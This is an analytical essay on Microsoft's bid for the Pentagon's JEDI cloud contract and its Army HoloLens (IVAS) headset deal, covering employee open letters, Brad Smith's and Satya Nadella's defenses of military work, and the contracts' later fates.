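# Microsoft's Defense of Military AI Work and Employee Dissent over JEDI and HoloLens

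## What was the JEDI contract, and why did Microsoft employees oppose the bid?

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a plan by the US Department of Defense to move most of its computing onto a single company's cloud, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft submitted a bid on 12 October 2018. The same day, an anonymous group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter asking the company not to pursue the contract, because the group's members did not want to build technology for war. Two weeks later, Microsoft publicly pledged to provide its best technology to the US military, and in February 2019 other workers protested against an Army contract for HoloLens, the company's augmented-reality headset.

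Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Brad Smith, its president, responded on the company's behalf, and Smith wrote the fullest defense of its military work. Microsoft had by then adopted six principles for responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In their letter, employees judged the bid by these principles.

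### One cloud for the whole department

A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power from its own data centers, so customers don't have to run their own. At a public event for suppliers on 7 March 2018, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer said it had 3.4 million users, about 4 million devices, more than 1,700 data centers and some 500 separate cloud projects (Ferdinando, 2018). JEDI was meant to provide a general-purpose cloud for most of the Pentagon's systems, at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels, from headquarters to troops in the field.

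The $10 billion was a ceiling. The Defense Department guaranteed the winner only $1 million and an initial two years, with options that could extend the contract to ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Program*.

US law favors using several suppliers for contracts of this kind, so the Pentagon had to justify choosing one. Its contracting officer estimated that administering several contracts would cost an extra $500 million, and argued that "seams" between clouds would create security risks and make it harder to pool data. In a report to Congress, described in *Pentagon eases secrecy over cloud contract* (Capaccio, 2018), the department added that staff would make mistakes when configuring the links between clouds by hand, and that equipment from several suppliers would crowd ships and forward bases, where space is short. It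 also said that ordering each piece of work separately from a pool of suppliers would be slow.

Much of the industry opposed the plan for a single cloud. IBM objected that it would give attackers a single target, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid*. Many companies also expected the whole contract to go to Amazon, the largest cloud provider, which already held a cloud contract with the CIA. Oracle led a loose coalition that wanted the Pentagon to split the work, and people familiar with the matter told Capaccio that Microsoft belonged to it. Microsoft's objection at that stage was thus about how many companies would win, while employees disputed whether a technology company should do the work at all.

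The dispute started over JEDI's link to AI, which the Pentagon stated openly. File storage and email alone would probably not have caused it. Machine learning needs large amounts of data in one place and the computing power to process them, and the department told Congress that without a common environment for both, AI would be less effective for its forces. Robert Daigle, who directed the Pentagon's cost analysis, told reporters in April 2018 that processing data at machine speed would be critical in future wars, according to the Department of Defense's *Cloud Data to Give Warfighters Edge to ‘Dominate’ in Battlefield*. Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* gives two examples of what a shared cloud could improve: automated analysis of surveillance images and mass translation of intercepted documents. Either could support combat, but JEDI was a contract for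 infrastructure, not weapons, and the military would decide what to run on it.

### Google, Project Maven and the withdrawal from JEDI

Workers at Google had shown a few months earlier that such a protest could succeed. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed an internal petition, Fortune (2018) reported. They asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, according to Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or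 for surveillance outside internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed that pledge from its website in February 2025 and in spring 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Google withdrew from JEDI on 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due. ITPro Today's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (2018) reports a spokesman's explanation that Google could not be sure the contract would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the work were outside its government certifications. The spokesman added that Google would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had opened it to several suppliers.

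Google's withdrawal from the JEDI bidding is a less clear precedent for employee pressure than Maven. The Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, credited sustained pressure from workers, and the Microsoft employees wrote that Google's executives had been left with no choice. But Google lacked the clearances for part of the work, so it had poor prospects in a winner-take-all contest whatever its staff thought. Its statement is consistent both with ethical concerns having decided the matter and with their having been the more presentable of two sufficient reasons.

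### The letter's arguments

The JEDI letter followed an unsuccessful employee protest at Microsoft earlier in 2018. Employees had demanded that the company drop a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, but Nadella defended the agency work and the company kept the contract.

The employees began with a remark by John Gibson, the Pentagon's chief management officer, who told suppliers at the March event that "this program is truly about increasing the lethality of our department". CRN's *Employees To Microsoft* shows that they quoted those words but left out the end of the sentence, in which Gibson spoke of providing the best resources to men and women in uniform. The cut makes the remark sound harsher without changing its sense. A month later Gibson told reporters that increasing lethality was Defense Secretary James Mattis's first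 priority and that the department saw JEDI "as doing just that".

Another speaker in March, Brigadier General David Krumm, described the same aim from the soldiers' side. He asked the audience to walk through Arlington National Cemetery, across from the venue, and said that better information in battle would mean fewer graves of young service members. The employees objected to the killing, even if the system might also save lives. They wrote that they had joined Microsoft to empower people, not "with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality". They also pointed out that the Trump administration would oversee the force in question.

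The employees also complained that the contract was "massive in scope and shrouded in secrecy", so workers could hardly know what they would be building. Taken literally, this is overstated, since the department had held an open industry day, published two draft requests for proposals and received more than 1,500 comments on them. But it was reluctant to explain itself. When companies asked in April why it wanted a single winner, it replied, "This rationale is not going to be published at this time." It also restricted access to its report to Congress until congressional staff complained and a reporter asked about it.

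The employees' argument is stronger as an objection to how the cloud could be used than as an objection to the tender. According to the Congressional Research Service, the supplier had to give JEDI users new commercial services rapidly and did not need separate infrastructure for unclassified work. An engineer who improved image recognition for ordinary customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could therefore also be improving it for the Pentagon without joining a military project. That engineer would not be able to see how classified users applied it. The employees asked how the people who build these services would know whether their work was aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing", and the published terms contained no answer.

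The employees also argued that under the ethical AI guidelines in Microsoft's recent book, *The Future Computed*, JEDI should go before the company's internal ethics committee, Aether. Smith and the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz had founded Aether in 2016, according to Horvitz's page *Aether Committee*. The employees had little faith in the committee, which they called "an opaque ethics body", and wrote that executives were "on track to betray these principles in exchange for short-term profits."

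"Betray" is too strong a word, because Microsoft's six principles, unlike Google's pledge, do not mention weapons or war. The employees seem to have noticed this gap, since they also asked what Microsoft's principles were on the "violent application" of AI. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI* (2018), they wanted principles modeled on Google's. They could still fairly complain that the existing principles did not settle whether Microsoft should bid on JEDI, and that no one outside a closed committee could see how the company would decide.

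The employees last addressed the objection that another company would do the work. They asked workers at that company to refuse as well, and added, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position." The moral claim is sound enough. A person can decline to do something without first proving that nobody else will do it, and if everyone took part because someone else otherwise would, no one would ever refuse. But the appeal was a weak plan for stopping JEDI. Amazon, IBM and Oracle also submitted proposals, and Amazon was the favorite, so a withdrawal by Microsoft alone would most likely have changed the supplier and little else. To stop the project, employees at all four companies would have had to persuade their employers to withdraw.

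### Who wrote it, and when

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the letter or how many people supported it. Unlike the Google petition, which had thousands of signatures, it gave neither names nor a number. FedScoop's *‘Don’t bid on JEDI,’ employees tell Microsoft* (2018) noted that the letter was posted on the blogging site Medium by an account that had never published before and had no verifiable link to Microsoft staff. According to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*, Medium confirmed that Microsoft employees had written the letter, but the article does not explain how Medium knew. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company could not verify the letter's authenticity and always encouraged employees to share their views. The letter is reasonable evidence that some employees objected, but its statement that "many" did rests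 on the writers' word.

The Pentagon issued its final request for proposals on 26 July 2018. Smith wrote in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the company "readily decided this summer" to compete. It submitted its bid on the deadline, 12 October. (The Congressional Research Service gives the closing date as 9 October, but Microsoft's statement and the trade press give 12 October.) The letter appeared a few hours after the deadline, so "don't bid on JEDI" was by then a request to withdraw. It is unknown whether the writers had approached the company's leaders beforehand.

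### Award, lawsuit and cancellation

The Pentagon narrowed the field to Amazon and Microsoft in April 2019 and chose Microsoft on 25 October. Amazon filed a legal protest in November, questioning Microsoft's technical ability to do the work and alleging that President Trump's hostility to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had tainted the decision. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020) cites, as part of the background to such allegations, a book by a former member of Mattis's staff, who wrote that Trump had called Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid.

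In 2020 a judge issued an injunction that barred Microsoft from working with the department on JEDI while Amazon's case continued, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*. The Pentagon reviewed its choice and picked Microsoft again. In April 2021 the court let the case proceed, so judges might examine the question of political influence. *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the termination to the further delays expected from this ruling.

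The Pentagon canceled JEDI on 6 July 2021. The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* officially attributed the decision to evolving requirements, advances in the industry and the department's better understanding of clouds. Its acting chief information officer, John Sherman, said that users now needed several clouds, which reversed much of the case the department had made to Congress three years before. Microsoft's *The decision to end prolonged litigation charts a new path forward* emphasized the lawsuit. It described a choice between what could be years more in court and a different route, and called for reform of the rules that let one bidder delay a contract for so long. The two explanations are compatible, since three years of delay had given both the technology and the Pentagon's needs time to change.

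Neither explanation cites employee protest as a factor, nor does the CSIS analysis, and the course of events gives no reason to add it. Microsoft kept its bid in after the employees' letter and won the contract. A rival that wanted the work for itself then held JEDI up with 20 months of litigation, during which Microsoft kept investing to meet the contract's requirements. When the Pentagon canceled JEDI, Microsoft said it looked forward to competing for the next contract.

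In December 2022 the department awarded JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). It covers the same three classification levels as JEDI and, like JEDI, reaches troops in the field. Google, whose withdrawal from the JEDI bidding the Microsoft employees had cited as an example to follow, joined once the Pentagon had opened the work to several suppliers.

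## How did Microsoft justify supplying the US military?

Smith and Nadella addressed the objections at Microsoft's monthly employee Q&A on 25 October 2018, thirteen days after the JEDI letter. The next day Smith published the company's position, including the October 2018 pledge, on Microsoft's blog. He based it on three convictions. The first was that the people who defend the United States should have the nation's best technology, including Microsoft's. The second was that the company should use its knowledge and voice to address the ethical questions that AI raises for weapons and warfare. The third was that employees who disagree can look for other work inside the company, which Microsoft calls talent mobility.

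The post and Smith's statements over the following year or so relied mainly on two arguments. The first is that elected governments control the military in a democracy, so companies should not decide what the military may do. The second is that companies that stop selling to the military have less say in how it uses new technology. Both arguments have some merit, but neither justifies the unconditional promise that Smith wanted to support.

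### The post of 26 October 2018

Smith based the first conviction partly on Microsoft's history with the military and partly on a sense of obligation to the country and its soldiers. Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades, and the department already used its products in offices, bases, ships and aircraft. Smith wrote that everyone who lives in the US depends on its defense, and that Microsoft had prospered for 43 years from what the country offers. He credited American soldiers with helping to free enslaved people in the Civil War and liberate Western Europe in the Second World War, and with still providing help after hurricanes and floods. He acknowledged that the military's record has blemishes.

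These examples show that the US has fought just wars, but not that it will fight only just ones, so anyone who promises it technology without conditions needs some assurance about unjust wars. Smith relied on civilian control and the law for that assurance. He wrote that the executive branch, Congress and the courts control the military. Arguments about just war go back to Cicero, and since the mid-1800s the US has had to deal with new chemical, biological, nuclear and, most recently, cyber weapons. Laws on such weapons, Smith wrote, had "proven to be vital" for the whole world.

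Smith called for more laws to address the dangers of military AI, including autonomous weapons, and said Microsoft would push for them across the government. He added that nobody could expect wise rules if the people who know the technology best "withdraw from the conversation".

The problem with this history is that the first treaties restricting nuclear weapons came more than a decade after the US dropped atomic bombs in 1945. In 2018 the general laws of war applied to AI, but few rules dealt with it specifically, and companies were already selling it. Smith promised to argue for rules and to deliver the technology in the meantime, but his post did not make the second promise depend on the first.

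The third conviction was about employees who would rather not take part. Smith wrote that Microsoft didn't expect everyone to support every position it takes, and that some employees live in other countries or are citizens of them. Anyone who wanted a different project or team, "for whatever reason", could look for one with help from human resources. Smith didn't guarantee a transfer, saying only that Microsoft "often" has open jobs. The policy is still a real concession to individual conscience, but it doesn't affect whether Microsoft does the work. Employees also have to know that a project is military before they can ask to leave it for that reason, a problem the HoloLens workers raised the following February.

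Google had ruled out AI for weapons, but Smith's post didn't name any use of AI that Microsoft would refuse the US military. Smith brought up autonomous weapons and remarked that no military wants to wake up and find that machines have started a war, but he didn't say whether Microsoft would help build such weapons. MeriTalk noted that the company also didn't detail the policies it would argue for. Smith hedged only about foreign customers, saying that Microsoft would have to "work through these issues in other countries".

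In 2019, the Dutch peace organization PAX pressed the point in *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 technology companies from 12 countries about their activities and policies on lethal autonomous weapons. It placed Microsoft and Amazon among the companies at "highest risk" of contributing to such weapons, according to PAX's *Google and IBM aren't building lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the two had "so far refused to say no to killer robots". The survey indicates that the gap in Smith's post remained the next year, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft was making autonomous weapons, because PAX based its rankings on public statements, policies and military contracts.

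### From "the best" to "all"

Smith broadened his promise on 1 December 2018 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of defense officials and contractors in California. He said Microsoft would give the military the best technology, "all the technology we create. Full stop" (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to ‘all the technology we create’*, 2018).

Smith acknowledged "some angst" among technology workers, including Microsoft's. He recalled an email from an employee who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999, and who needed to think through the company's reasons for taking military contracts. Smith said he understood why someone with that background would hesitate. The Los Angeles Times noted that he didn't mention any resulting action or policy change. He also said that AI and autonomous systems concern everyone, not only "young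 people who happen to live on the West Coast". That is true, but it is a poor answer to the JEDI letter, in which employees asked for a say in what their own company sold, a narrower request than a say over national defense.

Smith returned to the forum in December 2019, when Microsoft had won JEDI and Amazon was suing over the award. Jeff Bezos, who also spoke there, said that when employees oppose defense work "it's the job of a senior leadership team to say no", according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Smith appealed instead to gratitude, saying that more than a million people serve in the US military and that each has pledged to die if necessary to keep others safe. He said Microsoft would naturally give them everything it makes, and asked, "How could we possibly not do that?"

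Soldiers' readiness to die is a strong reason to equip them well, but not to give them everything. Few people think it entitles them to chemical weapons, and Smith himself had praised the laws that govern such weapons. A War on the Rocks commentary attacking the HoloLens letter relied on a similar sense of obligation, pointing out that the military belonged to the country where Microsoft began and still has its headquarters. An obligation to one's country is a reason to help defend it, but it doesn't determine how to help or which products to supply.

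Microsoft also had a commercial interest, which Smith didn't mention when he appealed to duty. Besides JEDI, the Press Herald article describes a ten-year, $7.6 billion contract to move defense agencies' office systems to Microsoft 365. This interest doesn't make Smith's reasons insincere or wrong, but it helps explain why he attached no conditions to the pledge, since a bidder who lists forbidden uses gives the customer a reason to prefer a competitor.

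### *Tools and Weapons*

Smith set out his wider view of companies and governments in *Tools and Weapons*, a book written with Carol Ann Browne, a senior communications director at Microsoft. Penguin Press published it in September 2019, a month before the Pentagon chose Microsoft for JEDI, so Smith was still defending a bid when he promoted the book. Smith and Browne (2019) argued that companies and governments must both oversee technology, and that this work has to speed up as technology advances. Microsoft lists cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and the pandemic as the new subjects in the 2021 paperback, but no military contracts.

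"No one elected us," Smith wrote in the book, adding that it seemed "not just odd but undemocratic" to want technology companies to police the government. Cosson, in *Tool Without A Handle*, placed the remark in the book's discussion of facial recognition, after employees had objected to the possibility that the Trump administration's immigration authorities would use Microsoft's software. The remark was not about military sales, though it could pass for a defense of them. In a related passage, quoted in AI and Faith's *TOOLS AND WEAPONS*, Smith argued that governments should regulate digital technology more assertively because the public doesn't choose technology executives. This supports letting elected officials write rules for companies, but doesn't by itself establish a duty to sell those officials whatever they want.

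The book also answers employees who protested in 2018 over the separation of migrant families at the Mexican border. American University's *Tools and Weapons*, a review by Max Jentsch, recounts that employees wanted Microsoft to end all services to US Customs and Border Protection, and that Smith and the other executives refused. In Jentsch's summary, Smith thought it wasn't a technology company's place to pass judgment by denying access, which would have crippled the agency's operations. In an early 2020 interview, KUOW's *Microsoft President Brad Smith on consumer privacy*, Smith reasoned the same way about Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He said that if a company took away the agency's databases, officials could lose the records showing which migrants were related and had to stay together.

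The book also describes a trip to Washington during which an unnamed Trump adviser asked Smith why Microsoft, as an American company, wouldn't help the government spy on people in other countries. According to GeekWire, Smith asked whether the president's hotels would spy on their foreign guests and suggested that it wouldn't be good for the family business, and the adviser nodded. Smith evidently thought an American company could support its government and still turn down some of its requests.

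Discussing disagreements with staff in a Bloomberg interview about the book, Smith said that employees may not have "the right answers" but are "often asking the right questions", and that thinking about those questions had helped Microsoft find a principled path. He gave military sales as an example and repeated the company's October 2018 position that it would sell to the military and speak out on the ethics of AI and weapons. The questions may have improved Microsoft's explanation of its position, but Smith gave no example of them changing a sale.

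Reviewers mostly admired the book. Emmanuel wrote in a law-journal review, *Tools and Weapons*, that the book might be one of the most important of 2019. Cosson, who once worked at Microsoft, endorsed its approach but found some of the prescriptions "a bit anodyne", as if working together on a problem were a solution in itself. Cosson, Jentsch, AI and Faith and GeekWire judged the book on issues such as privacy, elections and regulation. None of them discussed JEDI, so their praise is little help in judging Smith's case for supplying the military.

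### Does respect for elected government mean selling to it?

The argument from democracy works well against a company that sells software to an army and then switches it off because it dislikes a war. Unelected executives would be overruling officials who answer to voters, and Smith understandably objected to that. Declining to bid is different because the government keeps all its authority. It can buy from another company, build the system itself, or ask Congress to compel the sale. A pacifist printer who turns down an order for recruiting posters hasn't taken control of the army. A company can likewise accept that elected officials decide what the military does without becoming their contractor.

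The best reply is that this distinction matters less when there are few suppliers. Only a handful of companies could build a cloud of JEDI's size. Had all of them refused, as the employees who wrote the letter hoped, the Pentagon might have had no such cloud for years, whatever Congress wanted, and a few companies' employees would in practice have made the decision. The border agency is a similar case, because an organization that runs on one company's software can't replace it in a week. Smith's argument is therefore strong against an industry-wide boycott, and against cutting off a customer that already depends on a service. It is weak against one company withdrawing from a tender with three rival bidders, which was all Microsoft could have done by itself.

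Smith didn't apply the argument consistently either. In the KUOW interview he complained that Amazon was "prepared to sell anything to anybody if it's legal", and said that Microsoft applied its own controls before governments passed laws, looking at particular uses and avoiding cutting off whole customers. Microsoft's lawsuits against the Obama and Trump administrations are consistent with respect for elected government, since the courts are part of it. Its refusal to sell facial recognition to a California police force for use at traffic stops is harder to reconcile with that principle, because the police also answer to elected officials. If Microsoft could refuse the police a lawful use because it would harm people, being unelected can't explain why it should supply the army with everything.

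Smith might say that defense is special because wrongly withholding a tool could mean losing a war. That is a serious argument, but it rests on consequences, which differ from one use to another. A translation service and a weapon that picks its own targets carry very different risks, so the argument would better support refusing a few uses than refusing none.

The book also supports such a list. Smith and Browne wrote that the greatest risk was that governments "will be too slow", and that Microsoft had learned to assume more responsibility "whether it was required by law or not". They also wanted governments to "regulate themselves" through international rules on their conduct. In PBS's *Brad Smith Pulls Back the Curtain on Microsoft* (2019), Smith said that Microsoft was asking governments to enact its principles on facial recognition and "applying them to ourselves immediately". Microsoft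 could have done the same for weapons in October 2018 by proposing a law that required human control over decisions to kill and following that rule until Congress acted. Elected officials could still have decided otherwise.

### Does a supplier that has promised everything keep any influence?

Smith's second argument was that "to withdraw from this market is to reduce our opportunity" to take part in the public debate about responsible use. *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military* (Knight, 2018) reported a similar view from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons. More than 2,400 AI researchers had recently pledged not to build such weapons, and Scharre thought they would have to do more than opt out if they wanted change.

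However, researchers and companies can do more than opt out without selling to the military. Researchers can testify to Congress, advise officers and draft rules, and companies can also take part in the debate from outside. PAX described Google, which had decided to leave Project Maven, as the leader on safeguards among large technology companies.

A supplier gains more specific advantages than a place in public debate. Its engineers can learn how a system behaves in the field, may meet the officials who write the requirements, and can build in a warning, a log or a safer default. Those are good reasons for a company with scruples to stay involved. A supplier ordinarily also has influence because it might refuse to supply its technology. Smith gave that up when he promised all of Microsoft's technology, "full stop". Officials who know that Microsoft will deliver regardless of the ethical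 discussion can hear its concerns without acting on them.

In Smith's defense, he had little leverage to give up in 2018. Amazon was the favorite to win JEDI, so a threat by Microsoft to withdraw would have carried little weight. At that year's Reagan forum, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that funds commercial prototypes, said that more companies were responding to the unit despite the protests at Google. With other suppliers available, Microsoft might well have achieved more as a trusted partner than as a reluctant one. The pledge was also a public statement, not a contract, so Microsoft could still bargain over the terms of each deal. And since it had promised only the technology it creates, it could choose not to create some things.

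This defense became weaker once Microsoft won JEDI, because switching to another company would have delayed the Pentagon. Microsoft had more bargaining power than at any point since the letter, yet in December Smith repeated the promise in equally broad terms.

If engagement works, some rule, contract term or planned use should have come out differently because Microsoft was involved. On PBS, Hari Sreenivasan raised the Pentagon contract and then asked Smith for an example of changing an agency's approach from the inside. Smith described the California police force. The example was fair, since Sreenivasan had asked about privacy and about government agencies in general. But it fits poorly with Smith's argument, because Microsoft's influence began when it refused the sale, before it worked with the police on the problem, and Smith had ruled out such a refusal for the military.

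Microsoft did speak out, as it had pledged. In September 2019 Smith told The Telegraph that governments urgently needed a "digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from lethal autonomous weapons, according to Computing's *Microsoft president Brad Smith calls for international convention*. He said in the same interview that machines must not "decide on their own to engage in combat and who to kill", according to Space Daily's *Microsoft President calls for urgent action to tackle rise of killer robots*. This position was much clearer than anything in the October 2018 post. Smith presented it as a rule for governments, though, and didn't make it a condition of Microsoft's own sales, which the company could have done without a treaty.

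## What did the HoloLens letter demand, and what happened to the Army contract?

On 28 November 2018, three days before Smith promised the military all of Microsoft's technology, the Army awarded the company a $479 million contract to turn its HoloLens headset into equipment for infantry. The Army called the program the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). In an open letter on 22 February 2019, a group of Microsoft workers demanded that the company cancel the contract. Microsoft refused, and in 2021 it won a production agreement worth up to $21.88 billion. But the headset did badly in soldiers' tests, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, a defense technology company.

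### What the Army wanted

HoloLens lays digital images over the wearer's view of the real world. Microsoft had mostly presented it as entertainment or as a tool for architects and engineers, but the company had already worked with the US and Israeli militaries on using it for training, according to Fin24.

The Army wanted soldiers to fight, rehearse and train with a single device. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, which each soldier would wear with a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The radio would pass data between soldiers in the same company. The display would also show the picture from the rifle's sight, sent wirelessly, so a soldier could aim without holding the rifle up to one eye.

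The Army also wanted AI in the headset. *Microsoft Wins $480 Million Augmented Reality Army Contract Amid Employee Protests* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that machine learning would identify objects and targets, and other algorithms would suggest routes and detect threats such as tripwires. Microsoft had two years to deliver 2,500 headsets with a basic set of functions. The Army might then buy more than 100,000, which was more than all the HoloLens headsets sold by early 2019.

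The contract's stated objective included "increased lethality, mobility, and situational awareness". Soldiers would "detect, decide and engage before the enemy", according to a government description quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft wins US$480M contract to provide U.S. army with augmented reality prototypes* (2018). The U.S. Army's *Army conducts major milestone tests in development of next gen fighting system* reported that a general later defined lethality more mildly at a demonstration of the headset, saying it "means we can see, designate and move quickly" when visibility is poor. But soldiers designate targets in order to shoot at them, so the workers didn't misread the word.

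### Had Microsoft started making weapons?

The workers mainly argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military but had "never crossed the line into weapons development" until IVAS. They wrote that HoloLens, as used in IVAS, was "designed to help people kill". BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reproduces their letter in full.

Comparing IVAS with JEDI helps test this claim. The military would have decided what to run on the JEDI cloud. With IVAS, the Army specified a combat use in advance, and Microsoft's engineers had to build features that an architect wouldn't need, such as the link to the rifle. Gizmodo Australia drew a similar contrast, writing that cloud contracts and even Google's drone work helped the military "at an arm's length", while IVAS was closer to actual warfare.

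The workers had therefore found a real difference, though calling the headset a "weapon" is debatable. It doesn't fire anything, and some of the functions the Army asked for, such as monitoring for concussion, protect the wearer. The best evidence for calling it a weapon is its link to the rifle, which makes the headset part of how the rifle is aimed.

The difference is also less sharp than the workers suggested, because IVAS relied on general technology too. Microsoft (2021) described the headset as "augmented by Microsoft Azure cloud services", so engineers who worked only on Azure also contributed to it indirectly. If Microsoft should refuse only weapons development, JEDI was probably acceptable, although the JEDI letter had also objected to that contract on grounds of lethality. The HoloLens workers left this unresolved, because they began by refusing to create "technology for warfare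 and oppression", which could cover a military cloud, but asked Microsoft to give up only weapons work.

Their argument that IVAS would turn warfare into a "video game" and distance soldiers from bloodshed is weaker. They offered no evidence, and infantry looking through a transparent display are still within range of the enemy, unlike drone pilots. Better information might even spare civilians. *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019), a commentary on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, allowed for that possibility, though it was otherwise very critical of Microsoft.

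### The three demands and talent mobility

The workers demanded that Microsoft cancel the IVAS contract. They also demanded that it stop developing any weapons technology and publish an acceptable use policy that made this commitment clear. Finally, they wanted an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy and publicly confirm that Microsoft was complying with it.

The JEDI letter had asked for a review by Aether, but the HoloLens workers no longer thought an internal committee was enough. They called Aether opaque and took the IVAS contract as proof that it couldn't prevent weapons development. That inference assumes Aether had reviewed the contract and had the authority to stop it, which the workers didn't show. But they had no way of finding out, and Microsoft declined to tell reporters how the committee operated, so it was reasonable to ask for a board that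 would report publicly.

The policy was also meant to fix a problem with talent mobility, the option to transfer that Smith offered employees who object to a project. Many engineers had contributed to HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play games. A transfer in 2019 could spare them further military work without undoing their earlier contributions. The workers wrote that these engineers had "lost their ability to make decisions about what they work on".

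This goes too far as a claim to control past work. If every contributor could veto later uses, a company could hardly sell a general-purpose product. The published policy the employees asked for was more modest, since it would tell engineers the limits before they started. Microsoft could reply that Smith had given everyone notice in December 2018, when he promised the military all the technology the company creates. But that promise made the option to move to other projects less valuable, since an engineer who leaves HoloLens for a game or a medical product can't be sure the Army won't want that product next.

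### How much support did the letter have?

More than 50 employees had signed the letter when it came out on a Friday, and more than 100 had by late that evening. By Monday the organizers claimed over 250 signatures, according to Gizmodo. Microsoft employed more than 130,000 people, so even the highest figure is about one employee in 500. Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) reported that, according to a representative of the group, all the signers were choosing to remain anonymous, so outsiders could not check the count. Gizmodo added that it was unknown how many of the signers, if any, worked on HoloLens, although the argument about talent mobility mostly concerns those engineers.

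The number of signatures is evidence of some organized opposition, but it doesn't establish what most employees thought. Some may never have seen the letter, and others may have agreed but been afraid to sign. Employees who protested later that year against a contract between GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, and the immigration agency ICE asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to Fortune (2019). If the HoloLens workers had the same fear, the number of signatures understates the opposition. But that is no reason to assume that most employees privately opposed the contract. Hundreds of Microsoft workers had signed a 2018 petition against the company's own ICE contract, and thousands at Google had signed one against Project Maven, so fear doesn't always keep the number of signatures this low.

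### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft responded the same day that it was "committed to providing our technology to the U.S. Department of Defense", including the Army under this contract. It also promised to stay engaged with the ethical and policy questions about AI and the military. O'Brien (2019) noted in *Microsoft workers protest use of HoloLens headsets for war* that the company didn't address the workers' specific demands but pointed to Smith's October post. Smith had published that post a month before the Army awarded the contract, and it doesn't answer the claim that IVAS was a new kind of work.

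Nadella spoke about the letter on 25 February at Mobile World Congress, a trade show in Barcelona where he had presented the HoloLens 2 the day before. He told CNN (2019) that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He said the company had been "very transparent" about this decision and would continue its dialogue with employees. He added that the matter wasn't about "arbitrary action by a single company" or about "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people" in a company.

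By that reasoning, even a petition signed by most of the workforce would have received the same answer. This is consistent with Smith's argument that companies shouldn't overrule elected governments. But if 100,000 employees couldn't change the decision, it is hard to see what the dialogue could achieve beyond explaining it to them.

The Opinio Juris commentary objected to the word "withhold", because Microsoft was developing new technology for the Army and wasn't just agreeing to sell what it already had. This is a good objection, since a company that declines to invent something isn't withholding it. Selling soldiers the same HoloLens 2 that a hospital can buy would fit Nadella's description, but the later stages of IVAS required hardware beyond anything then publicly available. The commentary also accused Microsoft of using democracy as an excuse not to reflect on the consequences, which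 is harder to establish. Tidey reports in *Microsoft employees demand military contract be dropped* that Microsoft said it "gave this issue careful consideration", but the company again cited the October post and not a review of IVAS.

### The production agreement and the soldiers' tests

The Army went ahead with testing the headset with soldiers in March 2019, a month after the letter. On 26 March 2021, it awarded Microsoft a fixed-price agreement to manufacture the headset, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *IVAS Production Contract Award* (2021). Fortune (2021) reported that the deal would equip more than 120,000 soldiers. According to Breaking Defense, the agreement could run for ten years and be worth up to $21.88 billion. Congress was more skeptical than the Army and had cut the program's 2021 funding by $230 million.

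The Army and Microsoft used soldiers' feedback to develop the headset's design, but according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022), officials never set a minimum level of soldier acceptance. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use. The Army called that figure misleading because it was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. It also pointed out that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision goggles and machine guns. The Army was right about the figure, but its comparison would have been more persuasive if the headset had worked well.

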